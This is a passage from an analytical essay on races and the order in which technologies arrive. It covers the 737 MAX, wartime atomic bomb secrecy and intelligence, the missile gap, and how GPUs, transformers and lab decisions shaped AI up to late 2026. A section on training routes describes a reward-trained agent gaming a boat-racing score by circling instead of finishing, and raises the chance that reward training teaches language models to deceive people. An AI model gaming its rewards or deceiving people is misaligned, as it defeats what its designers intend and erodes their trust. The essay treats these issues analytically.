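A company that releases an unsafe product also risks its reputation. In 2011 Boeing decided to put new engines on its old 737 instead of designing a new aircraft, partly because Airbus was winning orders for a more efficient version of its A320. Two of the resulting 737 MAX planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Regulators grounded the model for 20 months, and the crisis cost Boeing more than $20 billion. The prospect of such losses should encourage other manufacturers to be careful. But customers can reward safety only if they can judge it before they buy, and Boeing's customers learned about the problem from the crashes.

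Reputation may depend more on being first than on the quality of the work, even when everyone can see that quality. Protein structures come with public quality scores, yet scientists still rushed the important ones. Some journals have tried to change this by promising not to penalise a paper because another team published first. In the Armstrong model's terms, such a policy reduces enmity because teams lose less by coming second.

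A secure lead removes the pressure more directly, and structural biologists once had a custom that provided one. According to Hill and Stein, when someone in the field's early days announced that they had grown crystals of a protein, others usually left them alone to work out its structure. Scientists still competed to grow the crystals, and having several teams try was useful because success was uncertain. The winner could then take time over the structure. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved structures became scarcer.

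A developer with a secure lead can still be unsafe. In *Racing to Ruin*, even a firm with no competitor continues until the danger outweighs the extra profit to itself, and it ignores harm to anyone else. A large lead also reduces risk only if the leader knows how large it is. In the Armstrong model, a team with a lead of 0.6 and an enmity of 1 would choose a safety level of 0.6. If everyone wrongly believed that the lead was only 0.2, the team would choose 0.2, and the chance of disaster would double from 40 to 80 per cent.

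## Did fear of a rival decide how the atomic bomb arrived?

From mid-1942, the United States raced to build an atomic bomb before Germany, which had just decided not to attempt one. American leaders didn't know this, and by the time they were fairly sure of it, they had other reasons to finish. Fear of a German bomb had a large effect on when nuclear weapons arrived, though they would probably have existed eventually without it. If they had arrived even a year later, probably nobody would have used them in the Second World War.

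### A discovery just before a war

In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, found that neutrons could split uranium. The physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch, both refugees from the Nazis, worked out the basic theory of fission within weeks. The news became public in January 1939, eight months before war began in Europe.

Without Hahn, the discovery of fission would have been delayed only very briefly. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, quotes the Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence, who wrote after the war that his laboratory would have found fission within a few weeks. Fission could also easily have been discovered years earlier. Enrico Fermi's team in Rome had split uranium in 1934, but thought they had made new, heavier elements. According to Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, the chemist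 Ida Noddack suggested that year that the nuclei were breaking apart, but she offered no proof and had little influence. Several laboratories were close to the answer in 1938, after all making the same mistake for four years.

If someone had followed up Noddack's idea, Hitler's government would have had nearly five years of peace to consider fission, instead of eight months.

### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

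Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, before anyone knew of a material that could sustain one. He patented the idea in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. Physics World's *Leo Szilard the physicist who envisaged nuclear weapons* reports that Szilard was later glad he hadn't begun looking for a suitable material in Britain, because success might have given Germany the bomb first.

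When Szilard heard about fission in New York, he wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on it. The urgent question was whether each fission released enough neutrons to cause further fissions. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reconstructs the physicists' responses from letters and cables. Fermi, by then at Columbia University, at first replied "Nuts!" because he doubted that a bomb was possible and thought that scientists had a duty to publish. In March 1939, days after German troops occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, he gave way to the majority and asked the Physical Review to hold back his group's paper. A laboratory in Washington promised to cooperate, two leading British physicists offered their support, and Niels Bohr agreed to the plan despite his doubts.

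Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused to withhold its results. Szilard had written to him in February that a cable might follow, but none came for two months, and the team published its first results in the meantime. When the cable arrived, it seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group, and the French doubted that everyone else would stay silent. An American news service had also wrongly reported that scientists in Washington had already made the same discovery. If others published first, the team might lose the credit and, with it, the money to develop nuclear power. The structural biologists who rushed their protein models had a similar fear.

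On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). It convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. German scientists wrote to the education ministry and the war office, and in Britain George Thomson decided to warn his government. Katja Grace wrote a study of Szilard for MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's summary of the study, *New report* (2015), concludes that the French publication led several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes.

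Not publishing the measurement would probably not have kept it secret for long, because other laboratories could make the same one. But it only had to stay secret until September 1939, when the war began and scientists in France, Britain and Germany stopped publishing on fission anyway.

In 1940 Szilard, still trying to keep fission research secret, held back his own paper on reactors and persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to withhold one predicting the element now called plutonium. That June two Berkeley physicists published a closely related discovery without realising its relevance to bombs. Protests over their paper helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuade journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing them. Berkeley scientists discovered plutonium that December and wrote it up for the Physical Review, but the details stayed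 out of print until after the war, according to Inference (2021).

Ord reports that secrecy also alerted Soviet scientists, who inferred that America was working on a bomb when well-known physicists' names disappeared from the journals.

Wellerstein thinks this self-censorship was Szilard's most important contribution. He told Grace, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, that it gradually grew into the military secrecy of the wartime bomb project. The people who set up that secrecy expected it to be temporary, but much of it became permanent.

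### Did secrecy about graphite mislead the Germans?

In the spring of 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that graphite absorbs very few neutrons, which made it a suitable moderator for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the figure secret, but George Pegram, a senior colleague, took Szilard's side. German scientists made their own measurement soon afterwards and wrongly concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons. They relied on heavy water instead and never got enough of it. Weart suggests that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

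There are several reasons to doubt that secrecy mattered much. The Germans made the measurement error themselves, so secrecy mattered only if they would have read the American paper and believed it. Soviet physicists published results on graphite and heavy water, but Ord finds that the countries that could have used them seem not to have noticed. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, reported in 1941 that impurities could explain the bad measurement, and army officials appear to have decided that pure enough graphite would cost too much. Grace concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, but that this may have made little difference because the project was far behind for other reasons.

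### How refugees got governments to act

Szilard's best-known intervention was the letter to President Roosevelt that Albert Einstein signed in August 1939, warning that Germany might build a bomb. Roosevelt responded by setting up a committee under Lyman Briggs, a government scientist. Ord credits Szilard with the largest part in getting the American government involved. Wellerstein thinks the bomb would have arrived at about the same time without the letter, because Roosevelt had already heard about fission and another committee would have taken up the subject. By early 1941 Briggs's committee had concluded that nobody was likely to build a bomb soon. Spending figures also support Wellerstein's view, since the American programme spent $15 million in the three years to September 1942 and about $1.8 billion in the next three.

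Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees in Britain, had more effect. In 1940 they told the British government in a secret memorandum that a bomb was practicable. They argued that no shelter would protect people against a German bomb, so the best defence was to be able to threaten Germany with the same weapon. Frisch later explained that the idea behind the bomb was "reasonably obvious" and that some German scientist had very probably had it too.

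Their memorandum led to the MAUD Committee, a group of British scientists who reported in 1941 that a bomb was feasible, though beyond Britain's wartime means. Briggs received the report and filed it without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to America to find out why nobody had answered, and persuaded Lawrence that a bomb was feasible. Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, then took control of the uranium work from Briggs's committee. In 1942 the army took over what became the Manhattan Project.

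Wellerstein and Ord both think it unlikely that the United States would have had a bomb by the summer of 1945 without this British push. The push depended on a few people, and it nearly failed when Briggs left the British reports in his filing cabinet. Oliphant could only try to persuade those in charge. Wellerstein calls Bush probably the most important single person in getting the project started, because he had the power to turn a small research programme into an industrial one.

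### Germany's decision and the Allies' discovery of it

In June 1942 Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, discussed a bomb with the country's nuclear physicists. They expected it to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the workers and materials for other weapons. According to *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022), Hitler decided against a crash programme. Research on reactors continued on a small scale.

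Cost alone doesn't explain Germany's decision, since Ord notes that the country spent more on its V-2 rocket than America did on the bomb. Germany was also short of physicists, because half of its nuclear physicists with work cited before 1933 had emigrated. *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (Reed, 2025) also lists poor coordination as a cause.

That same month Arthur Compton, who led the bomb research in Chicago, warned Bush that the Germans might drop atomic bombs on America in 1943. Compton had no intelligence about the German project (Wellerstein, 2015, *When did the Allies know there wasn’t a German bomb?*). He assumed that German scientists knew what the Americans knew. This was roughly true, but the Germans had judged that a bomb would be much harder to build. Compton's fear seems to have been genuine, though it also helped him argue for a faster American programme.

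By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German atomic bomb project was making no real progress. It could track Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading nuclear physicist, all too easily, and it saw no sign of the factories a bomb would require. General Leslie Groves, who commanded the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he couldn't accept this as final while any real doubt remained. In November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of a mission that followed the Allied armies into Europe, concluded from captured documents and laboratories that Germany had no bomb. Groves seems to have remained unconvinced until the spring of 1945.

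### The project outlasts its motive

In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told a few members of Congress that America was probably in a race with the enemy. By June he was describing the race in the past tense. That month the Manhattan Project's workforce reached its peak of about 125,000. Construction made up about two-thirds of the project's cost, so cancelling it then would have saved far less than never starting.

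Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team, had joined to deter Germany from using a bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, published forty years later, he recalls hearing Groves say at dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, though he doesn't claim to remember the exact words. When it became clear late that year that Germany had given up on building a bomb, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. He was the only scientist to leave Los Alamos, the project's main laboratory, for this reason. Wellerstein notes that a biographer has suggested other factors in his departure.

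Rotblat's explanation of why his colleagues stayed is more useful than his report of one dinner. He said many wanted to see whether their calculations were right. Some thought a bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others worried about their careers. He thought most were content to let others decide how to use their work.

Some of those who stayed tried to influence that decision. In June 1945 Szilard and several colleagues in Chicago signed the Franck Report, which opposed a surprise attack on Japan. Szilard then organised a petition whose signers argued, according to the Nuclear Museum, that such attacks "could not be justified" until Japan had heard the peace terms and had a chance to surrender. By then Germany had been out of the war for two months. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August.

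### What would have changed the outcome?

We can separate the effects of identity, timing and belief by imagining three changes to this history. The conclusions are judgements, and those about when the bomb would have arrived are more reliable than those about its use.

| Change | Existence | Date | First owner | First use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refugee physicists in Britain or America | Same | Probably a year or more later | Probably still the United States | Probably not in the Second World War |
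| Fission found three years later | Same | Probably the late 1940s or after | Less certain | Not against Japan in 1945 |
| Accurate intelligence in mid-1942 | Same | Later, if leaders acted on it | Probably still the United States | Different only after a long enough delay |

In August 1940 US military intelligence advised against employing Fermi or Szilard on secret work. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books writes that if officials had listened, there would have been no atomic bomb. This is too strong, since all five major powers in the war had some kind of nuclear programme. A better argument is that the bomb would have come later without such scientists. Without Frisch and Peierls, Britain and America would probably have taken longer to see that a bomb was practicable. The United States planned to invade Japan in November 1945, so a bomb that came three months late might still have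 arrived during the war, but one that came a year late probably would not have.

Removing the refugees would also have slowed the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, who gave it detailed plans from Los Alamos, was a German refugee on the British team, and historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet programme one or two years. If the refugees had stayed and worked in Germany, it would have had a better chance of being first, but only a government without Nazi racial policies would have kept them.

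For fission to have been discovered later, researchers in Berkeley and Paris would have had to miss it as well as Hahn. The bomb took about six and a half years from discovery to first test. If fission had been discovered in December 1941, the same pace would have led to a test in the middle of 1948, though a peacetime government might have moved more slowly. Ord argues that governments hesitated to commit because nobody knew how much a bomb would cost or whether it would work. Without Hiroshima to show that it worked, America and the Soviet Union might have spent years on small secret programmes. Either could have finished first, and both sides might have had the bomb in the first war in which it was used, so a later bomb would not necessarily have been safer.

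Accurate intelligence could have helped only between the summer and the end of 1942, because Germany had made no decision before then and the American project was moving into production by the end of the year. *Did the Allies Know in 1942 About Nazi Germany's Poor Prospects* discusses a claim that Paul Rosbaud, a British spy in German scientific publishing, reported the decision at the time, but calls the evidence thin. Leaders would also have had to believe him. *Book Review Roundtable Nuclear Spies*, in Texas National Security Review, argues that Americans became confident only once the invasion gave them access to German scientists and laboratories.

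Even a good intelligence report on the German programme might not have stopped the Manhattan Project, because the project cost only $1.8 billion, compared with $296 billion for the American war effort. If a German monopoly on the bomb would have done $296 billion of damage, the project was worth its price as long as it removed more than a 0.6 per cent chance of that monopoly. No spy in 1942 could have made Groves 99.4 per cent sure that there would be no German monopoly.

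This calculation leaves out the harm that most concerns Belfield and Ruhl, which is that the project brought nuclear weapons forward for everybody, including the Soviet Union. They accept that the scientists were right to press for a bomb in 1942, given what they knew. Einstein said after the war that he "would have done nothing" if he had known that Germany would fail, though Wellerstein's view of the letter implies that his silence would have changed little.

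### The missile gap

Belfield and Ruhl's other example is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when many American experts believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in intercontinental missiles and might launch a surprise attack. In 1961, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets had four such missiles, while the United States had about forty. By then the United States had rushed to build its own. Belfield and Ruhl blame this rush for hastening the present situation, in which a president has only minutes to respond to a warning of attack.

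American restraint might not have delayed that situation for long, since Ord dates the first American missiles of this kind to 1959 and the first Soviet ones to 1960. But the mistake was easier to avoid than the one about Germany, because the US Army and Navy disputed the alarming estimates at the time, though other officials sidelined their objections.

Belfield and Ruhl think software is harder to check than missiles, which analysts could at least count. They cite the AI researcher Missy Cummings, who warns that a country could fake progress in AI and lead its rivals to spend heavily on copying abilities that nobody has.

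## Which early choices shaped the AI that arrived first?

Modern AI was built on chips that people had first bought to play video games, much as nuclear power stations were built to a design that the US Navy had paid for. Manufacturers developed graphics processing units (GPUs) to draw moving pictures, which means doing the same simple arithmetic for millions of pixels at once. In the late 2000s researchers found that GPUs were also very good at training neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting large numbers of internal settings. The leading AI systems are now all neural networks that run on GPUs or similar chips.

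Hooker (2020), a computer scientist then at Google, called this kind of luck the "hardware lottery". An idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits existing hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

### Why GPUs favoured neural networks

To calculate one layer of a neural network, a computer multiplies the inputs by settings called weights and adds up the results. A layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs needs 16 million multiplications, none of which depends on the result of another. A GPU has thousands of cores that can all multiply at the same time, while an ordinary processor has only a few cores, which are more powerful but work through a program mostly in sequence.

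By the 1980s researchers knew how to train neural networks, but ordinary processors were too slow to train big ones, and most of the field worked on other methods. Hooker calls the years that followed the "lost decades". In 2012 Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats in YouTube videos. A year later another team trained a network to do much the same task with four GPUs.

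Neural networks didn't strictly need GPUs, but without them only a company like Google could afford to train a large one. Computer Architecture Today compares Google's DistBelief system, which ran on tens of thousands of cores, with AlexNet, a network that researchers at the University of Toronto trained on two GPUs in the same year. AlexNet won a major image-recognition contest and led much of the field to switch to neural networks.

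Without gamers, researchers might have waited between six and seven years for ordinary processors to match what GPUs offered. This rough estimate assumes that GPUs made training ten times cheaper and that the performance of ordinary processors at a given price doubled every two years. GPUs probably had more effect on when neural networks succeeded than on whether they did, unless some other method had used those years to get ahead.

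Dean (2022), who led AI research at Google, recalls that the early successes then prompted designers to build chips that suited neural networks even better than GPUs did. Neural networks tolerate imprecise arithmetic, for example, so designers could use smaller multipliers and fit more of them on a chip.

The transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, also suited the hardware. Earlier recurrent networks read a text one word at a time, whereas a transformer in training processes all the words at once, which keeps a GPU's cores busy. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) argues that this fit with the hardware speeds up progress but may also lock researchers in to transformers. Its example of a neglected rival is text diffusion, in which a model starts with noise and refines a whole passage in stages.

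It is hard to tell whether the rivals lost because of the hardware or because they were worse. Hooker's example is that capsule networks, designed to keep track of how the parts of an object fit together, ran poorly on existing chips. Air Street Press' *who remembers capsule networks*, from an investor's blog, replies that elegant designs lost because they didn't scale. It adds that companies and governments have spent billions of dollars on neuromorphic chips, which imitate the brain's low-power operation, with little practical result. That weakens the idea that every rival lacked only an opportunity. But "scaling" usually means scaling on GPUs, so judging designs by how well they scale favours those that suit GPUs.

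Researchers also have some influence over which chips get made. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they write algorithms for new kinds of hardware before that hardware is widely available, which would help create a market for it. This is easier for a company that can order its own chips than for a university laboratory.

### Software, skills and AI that writes code

The available software also affects which research ideas succeed. Many early AI researchers used the programming languages LISP and Prolog, which suited programs that reason with symbols and logic, and Hooker thinks this helped keep neural networks out of favour. The advantage later shifted to neural networks. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, which let people program its GPUs for general calculations, and free software libraries then made neural networks easy to build. Students learned these tools, companies hired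 the students, and investors bought more GPUs for them to use.

Schieferdecker (2026), in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, extends Hooker's idea to AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks such as writing and testing a program. An organisation that uses one company's agents will gradually adapt its tests, records and working habits to them, and so come to depend on that company for its ability to make software. Schieferdecker calls this "software production lock-in". The argument is based on an analogy with cloud computing, where proprietary interfaces have made it costly to switch, and not on measurements of agents.

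*Declarative by Design, Assistable Only by Convention* (Ahmed and Deshpande, 2026) provides some experimental evidence for a related effect. Ahmed and Deshpande asked three AI coding assistants to build the same agent with each of ten frameworks, or software toolkits. They scored each framework from 0 to 1 on how often the assistants' code worked and how closely it resembled an expert's. Agno, which follows familiar conventions, scored 0.55, while DSPy, which has more original concepts, scored 0.07. They attribute DSPy's low score to the scarcity of examples in the assistants' training data.

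If DSPy scored low because AI assistants were unfamiliar with it, AI-written software has a new source of increasing returns, since popular tools generate more examples, assistants learn to use them better, and more people then choose them. But unfamiliarity may not be the whole reason. Even the human expert needed 88 lines of code with DSPy, compared with 54 with Agno, partly because DSPy had no built-in support for a common way of connecting tools.

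So far the makers of leading agents don't seem locked in to any framework. *Harness Engineering* (2026) searched roughly four million lines of code from eleven coding agents and found that none of them ran on the popular frameworks. Even Google's Gemini CLI used neither of Google's own. AI can also rewrite code for a different platform with little effort, which makes switching easier. Lock-in is therefore more likely to come from what a new supplier can't easily regenerate, such as years of private records in one company's format.

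### Decisions and delays

Chips and software explain why somebody would build large language models, but not why they were built when they were. Barnett and colleagues think individual decisions made little difference, because OpenAI trained GPT-4 only about two years after there was enough computing power to do it. They infer from Nvidia's revenue when there was enough.

A short lag means that GPT-4 couldn't have arrived much earlier, but another company might still have built it much later. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. If the cost of training such a model halves every year, and nobody except OpenAI would have risked more than $10 million, then without OpenAI the model would have come more than three years later, even though the chips existed. Nvidia's revenue also depended on people's decisions, since it grew partly because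 AI companies had already decided to buy GPUs.

Drago argues, by contrast, that a few choices brought general AI decades closer. Google published the transformer when secrecy might have been more profitable, donors backed OpenAI without expecting a return, and OpenAI released ChatGPT although most of its staff didn't expect it to succeed. As evidence, he says that experts' estimates of the time remaining until general AI have shrunk tenfold since 2020. But experts also shorten their forecasts when a problem turns out to be easier than they thought, and in that case these choices may not have changed the date by much.

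The delays below are judgements, based mainly on what other people were doing at the time.

| Decision | What others were doing | Likely delay without it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI starts as a non-profit, 2015 | DeepMind and Google already employed many of the leading researchers | Little directly, but OpenAI's later decisions depended on it |
| Google publishes the transformer, 2017 | Several groups used attention, its main ingredient, and Facebook had a translation model that also processed words in parallel | One to three years |
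| OpenAI bets on scale, 2018–2020 | Google had similar language models and more computing power | One to three years |
| OpenAI releases ChatGPT, 2022 | Google and Anthropic had chatbots that they hadn't released widely | Several months to two years |
| Meta shares the weights of LLaMA, 2023 | Others had published the weights of less capable models | About a year or less |

Nobody should add these delays together, because a company that took one of these steps late might have taken the next one quickly.

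Google's decision to publish the transformer mattered more for who came first than for whether the technology was developed. If Google had kept it secret, the company could still have used it, and others would probably have learned of it eventually, since all eight inventors later left. But OpenAI released its first transformer language model a year after the paper, and without the paper Google might have had several years to develop the idea alone.

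OpenAI's decision to train much larger models is the early choice most likely to have had a large effect on timing. Between 2018 and 2020 it went from a model with 117 million weights to GPT-3, with 175 billion. Its researchers had found that a model's errors fell in a regular way as they increased its size, data and computing power, so they could predict that a bigger model would be better before training it. Google could have afforded to do the same but had many other lines of research to fund. After GPT-3 showed that the approach worked, companies in several countries built models of similar size within about two years.

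ChatGPT brought little new technology, since OpenAI had offered developers a closely related model for months. It mainly changed what investors and competitors believed. Google rushed out a chatbot called Bard in response, and Microsoft added an OpenAI model to its search engine in February 2023. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google "dance".

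A small event can put a technology beyond anyone's control, as happened with LLaMA. Meta gave the model's weights only to researchers who applied for them, but somebody posted them online within about a week. Meta published the next version's weights itself. Open-weight models no longer depend on Meta, however, and by October 2026 the one with the best cybersecurity score came from the Chinese company Z.ai.

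### What the founders said they wanted

Many founders of the leading AI companies were thinking about the long-term consequences of AI, unlike the makers of graphics chips. Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, said in a 2011 interview that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders made Google agree to set up an ethics board.

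When OpenAI announced its founding in December 2015, it said it wanted to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Sam Altman had been more candid that May in an email to Elon Musk, which later came out in a lawsuit. He wrote that stopping AI was almost certainly impossible, so it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it was concerned about a race that left no time for safety precautions, and promised that if a careful rival came close to building general AI first, it would stop competing and help.

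Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Its *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) argues that some safety research is possible only on the most capable models, and admits that building them could speed up the field. According to the document, Anthropic trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 but used it for research, and did not begin to release it until the gap with public models had narrowed.

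Altman's private email is better evidence of motive than the public announcement, because companies write such statements partly to attract staff and donors. The email suggests that concern about AI and rivalry with Google were hard to separate. Frisch and Peierls had reasoned similarly about a German bomb. In AI, this reasoning led to one competitor after another. Google's purchase of DeepMind helped motivate OpenAI, and dissatisfaction with OpenAI helped motivate Anthropic.

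A favourable reading is that these founders made safety a normal part of the industry, which founders who didn't care about it might not have done. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed a way to train systems from human feedback, in which people compare two outputs and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied its precautions to how dangerous its models proved in tests. OpenAI published a comparable policy that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024.

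The same research can also be read unfavourably. Training with human feedback made language models polite and useful enough for millions of people to want them, which made ChatGPT possible and intensified the race. The safety policies are also weaker evidence than they seem from their dates, because the British government was asking AI companies for such policies in autumn 2023, and all the policies were voluntary.

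Both readings are probably right about different things. There is good evidence that OpenAI hastened competition in 2022 and 2023, since Google had a chatbot and wasn't in a hurry to release it. There is also good evidence that safety-minded founders employed people who developed methods the whole industry now uses. Whether those methods were worth the faster competition depends on what Google would have done with a longer lead. It might have used the time to be careful, or it might have done less safety research because nobody was competing with it for researchers who cared about safety.

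### From donations to the stock market

The bet on scale also changed who could pay for AI, and therefore whose motives shaped it. OpenAI's backers pledged $1 billion in 2015, but the non-profit received only about $130 million in donations. In 2019 OpenAI said it would need to invest billions of dollars. It set up a company that could pay investors a limited profit, and took $1 billion from Microsoft. If the research had needed only a few computers, it could have remained a charity's project for much longer.

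*Why do we need social singularity?* notes that entrepreneurs who had prospered in the dot-com era provided early funding for companies such as OpenAI, and that American government spending on research and computing had helped to produce that era.

Anthropic has always had investors, but its founders made it a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may weigh a public purpose against profit. It raised $124 million in its first funding round in 2021. On 19 November 2026 it sold shares to the public for about $81 billion, which the Associated Press described as the biggest flotation ever. This legal form lets directors put safety ahead of profit, but they now have to explain any expensive delay to a far larger group of shareholders, most of whom had no part in choosing the company's original aims.

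### How replaceable is one laboratory now?

The leading companies are now so close that losing one would barely delay the next level of ability. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many tests of AI models into a single scale. In October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI each scored 169, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166. In November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) names these two as the top models on the index, and Epoch AI described their scores as roughly equal.

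The gap in points can be turned into a delay:

delay without the leader = gap between the leader and the next company ÷ points gained per year.

The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. Without Anthropic, a model as capable as Fable 5.2 would therefore have arrived about a week later, from OpenAI. Google's three-point gap implies that the delay would have been two to three months if both companies had disappeared in October. Mantell and Stewart put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind the leaders on cybersecurity, so even if every company that keeps its weights private disappeared, the delay might be less than a year.

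These figures are less precise than they look. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports an earlier version of the scores, in which GPT-6 Astra had 166 points instead of 169. That revision is as large as the gap between Google and the leaders. The order also depends on the test. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts Fable 5.2 ahead. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, by Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design and law, but calls it bad at software engineering. Programmers might therefore feel Anthropic's absence for longer than mathematicians would.

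The calculation also assumes that the remaining companies would carry on at the same pace. They might speed up, because they could hire the missing company's staff. Drago cites Meta's reported offer of a billion dollars to a single researcher as a sign of how few people can advance the field. If he is right, the people are much harder to replace than the companies that employ them. But the remaining companies might slow down, because they would have one fewer rival and could not copy its discoveries. In Gan's model of the AI race, two companies develop more slowly than three. So a laboratory can have a large effect on how fast the others move, even if they could replace it almost perfectly as a supplier of AI.

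The same estimate for 2019 would be very different, because few organisations were then trying to build large language models. Without OpenAI, the field would have lost one team that could build them and the demonstration that they worked.

### Was human text a safer place to start?

In 2016 many researchers expected advanced AI to come from reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error to maximise a reward. DeepMind had used this method to master Atari games and Go. Language models, which learn mainly by predicting the next word in human-written text, became the main route to general ability instead, partly because of the decisions described above.

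Agents trained by reward can score well without doing what their designers intended. OpenAI once trained one to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, expecting it to finish the race. The agent instead drove in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly while its boat caught fire, and scored about 20 per cent more than human players. It had no way of knowing what its designers meant. A language model, by contrast, is trained on a great deal of text about what people mean by winning a race, and users can tell it in words what they want. It can also write out its reasoning for people to read. Early language models did little except produce text, so the public and researchers had several years to study them before companies gave them many tools.

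Human writing includes lies, scams and stories in which machines rebel, and a model that predicts text well has to learn their patterns. It also learns about computer security and biology. DeepMind's AlphaZero played chess better than any human, but nobody could have used it to write a computer virus. Because language models were useful to almost everyone, they attracted money and competitors much sooner than game-playing agents did.

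The distinction has also weakened because, since OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, companies have used reinforcement learning heavily to improve language models at mathematics, programming and work as agents. The order may still help, because a system that understands instructions before reward training begins is easier to correct than one that has never understood them. It helps less if reward training gradually overrides what the model learned from people, or teaches it to use its knowledge of people to deceive them.

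Which form of AI is safer can depend on whether we compare them at the same level of ability or in the same year. Suppose that general AI built from language models has a 5 per cent chance of causing catastrophe and arrives in 2030, while general AI built from reward-trained agents would have a 10 per cent chance but wouldn't arrive until 2045. If the extra 15 years of safety research would halve the second risk, the two routes are equally risky. Starting from text probably made AI safer at a given level of ability, but it is much less clear that it made the world safer, because it also seems to have made AI reach that level sooner.

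*Intelligence Sequencing and the Path-Dependence of Intelligence Evolution* (Williams, 2025) makes a more sweeping claim. It contrasts centrally controlled general AI with "decentralized collective intelligence", in which many people and machines solve problems together and nobody is in charge. Williams argues that whichever comes first becomes an attractor, a state that draws in later development and can't be escaped in practice. On this view, general AI would lead to monopoly and unlimited competition if it came first, whereas collective intelligence would lead to lasting cooperation.

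This is a conjecture, which Williams supports with analogies to physics, evolution and economic lock-in. Williams proposes simulations and historical studies to test it but doesn't carry them out. The analogy with lock-in is also incomplete, since rival technologies can sometimes share a market even in Arthur's model. The AI industry of late 2026, with several closely matched companies and open-weight models some months behind them, doesn't yet resemble either of the two end states.

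## Can anyone choose the order in which technologies arrive?

If the first form of general AI will shape everything after it, as Williams conjectures, people might try to choose which form comes first. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom made a broader proposal, which the physicist Michael Nielsen quotes at length in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024). Bostrom thought that people probably can't stop a technology with large commercial potential, because no ban is completely effective and many governments act independently. But he thought they could affect how fast technologies develop, and perhaps their order. He therefore argued that they should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less dangerous. He called this differential technological development.

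In 2022 Jonas Sandbrink and co-authors restated the principle in terms of how technologies affect one another. Anders Sandberg explains their version in *Differential Technology Development* using the example of coal power, which increases a risk. Carbon capture is a safety technology that makes coal power stations less harmful, sea walls are a defensive technology that protects people from some of the consequences, and solar panels are a substitute for the power stations.

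Suppose somebody will learn to make a dangerous virus in 2030 and somebody else will develop a vaccine against it in 2040, leaving people exposed for ten years. If governments delay the virus by three years and bring the vaccine forward by five, the dates become 2033 and 2035, and the exposure lasts two years. Both technologies still exist by 2040, but with a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe in each exposed year, the total risk falls from 18 per cent to 4 per cent.

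Speeding up all research would also narrow the gap. If research ran twice as fast from 2026, the virus would arrive in 2028 and the vaccine in 2033, five years apart instead of ten. Bostrom used similar reasoning in 2002 to argue for developing superintelligence early, since it could shorten the wait between dangerous nanotechnology and a defence against it. Nielsen replies that this isn't obvious at all, because superintelligence might help attackers more than defenders.

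Sandberg thinks the order of many technologies could easily have been different. He sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and having them first might have spared the Americas their worst epidemics. This shows that a better order was possible, but not that anybody could have brought it about on purpose.

### Solar power

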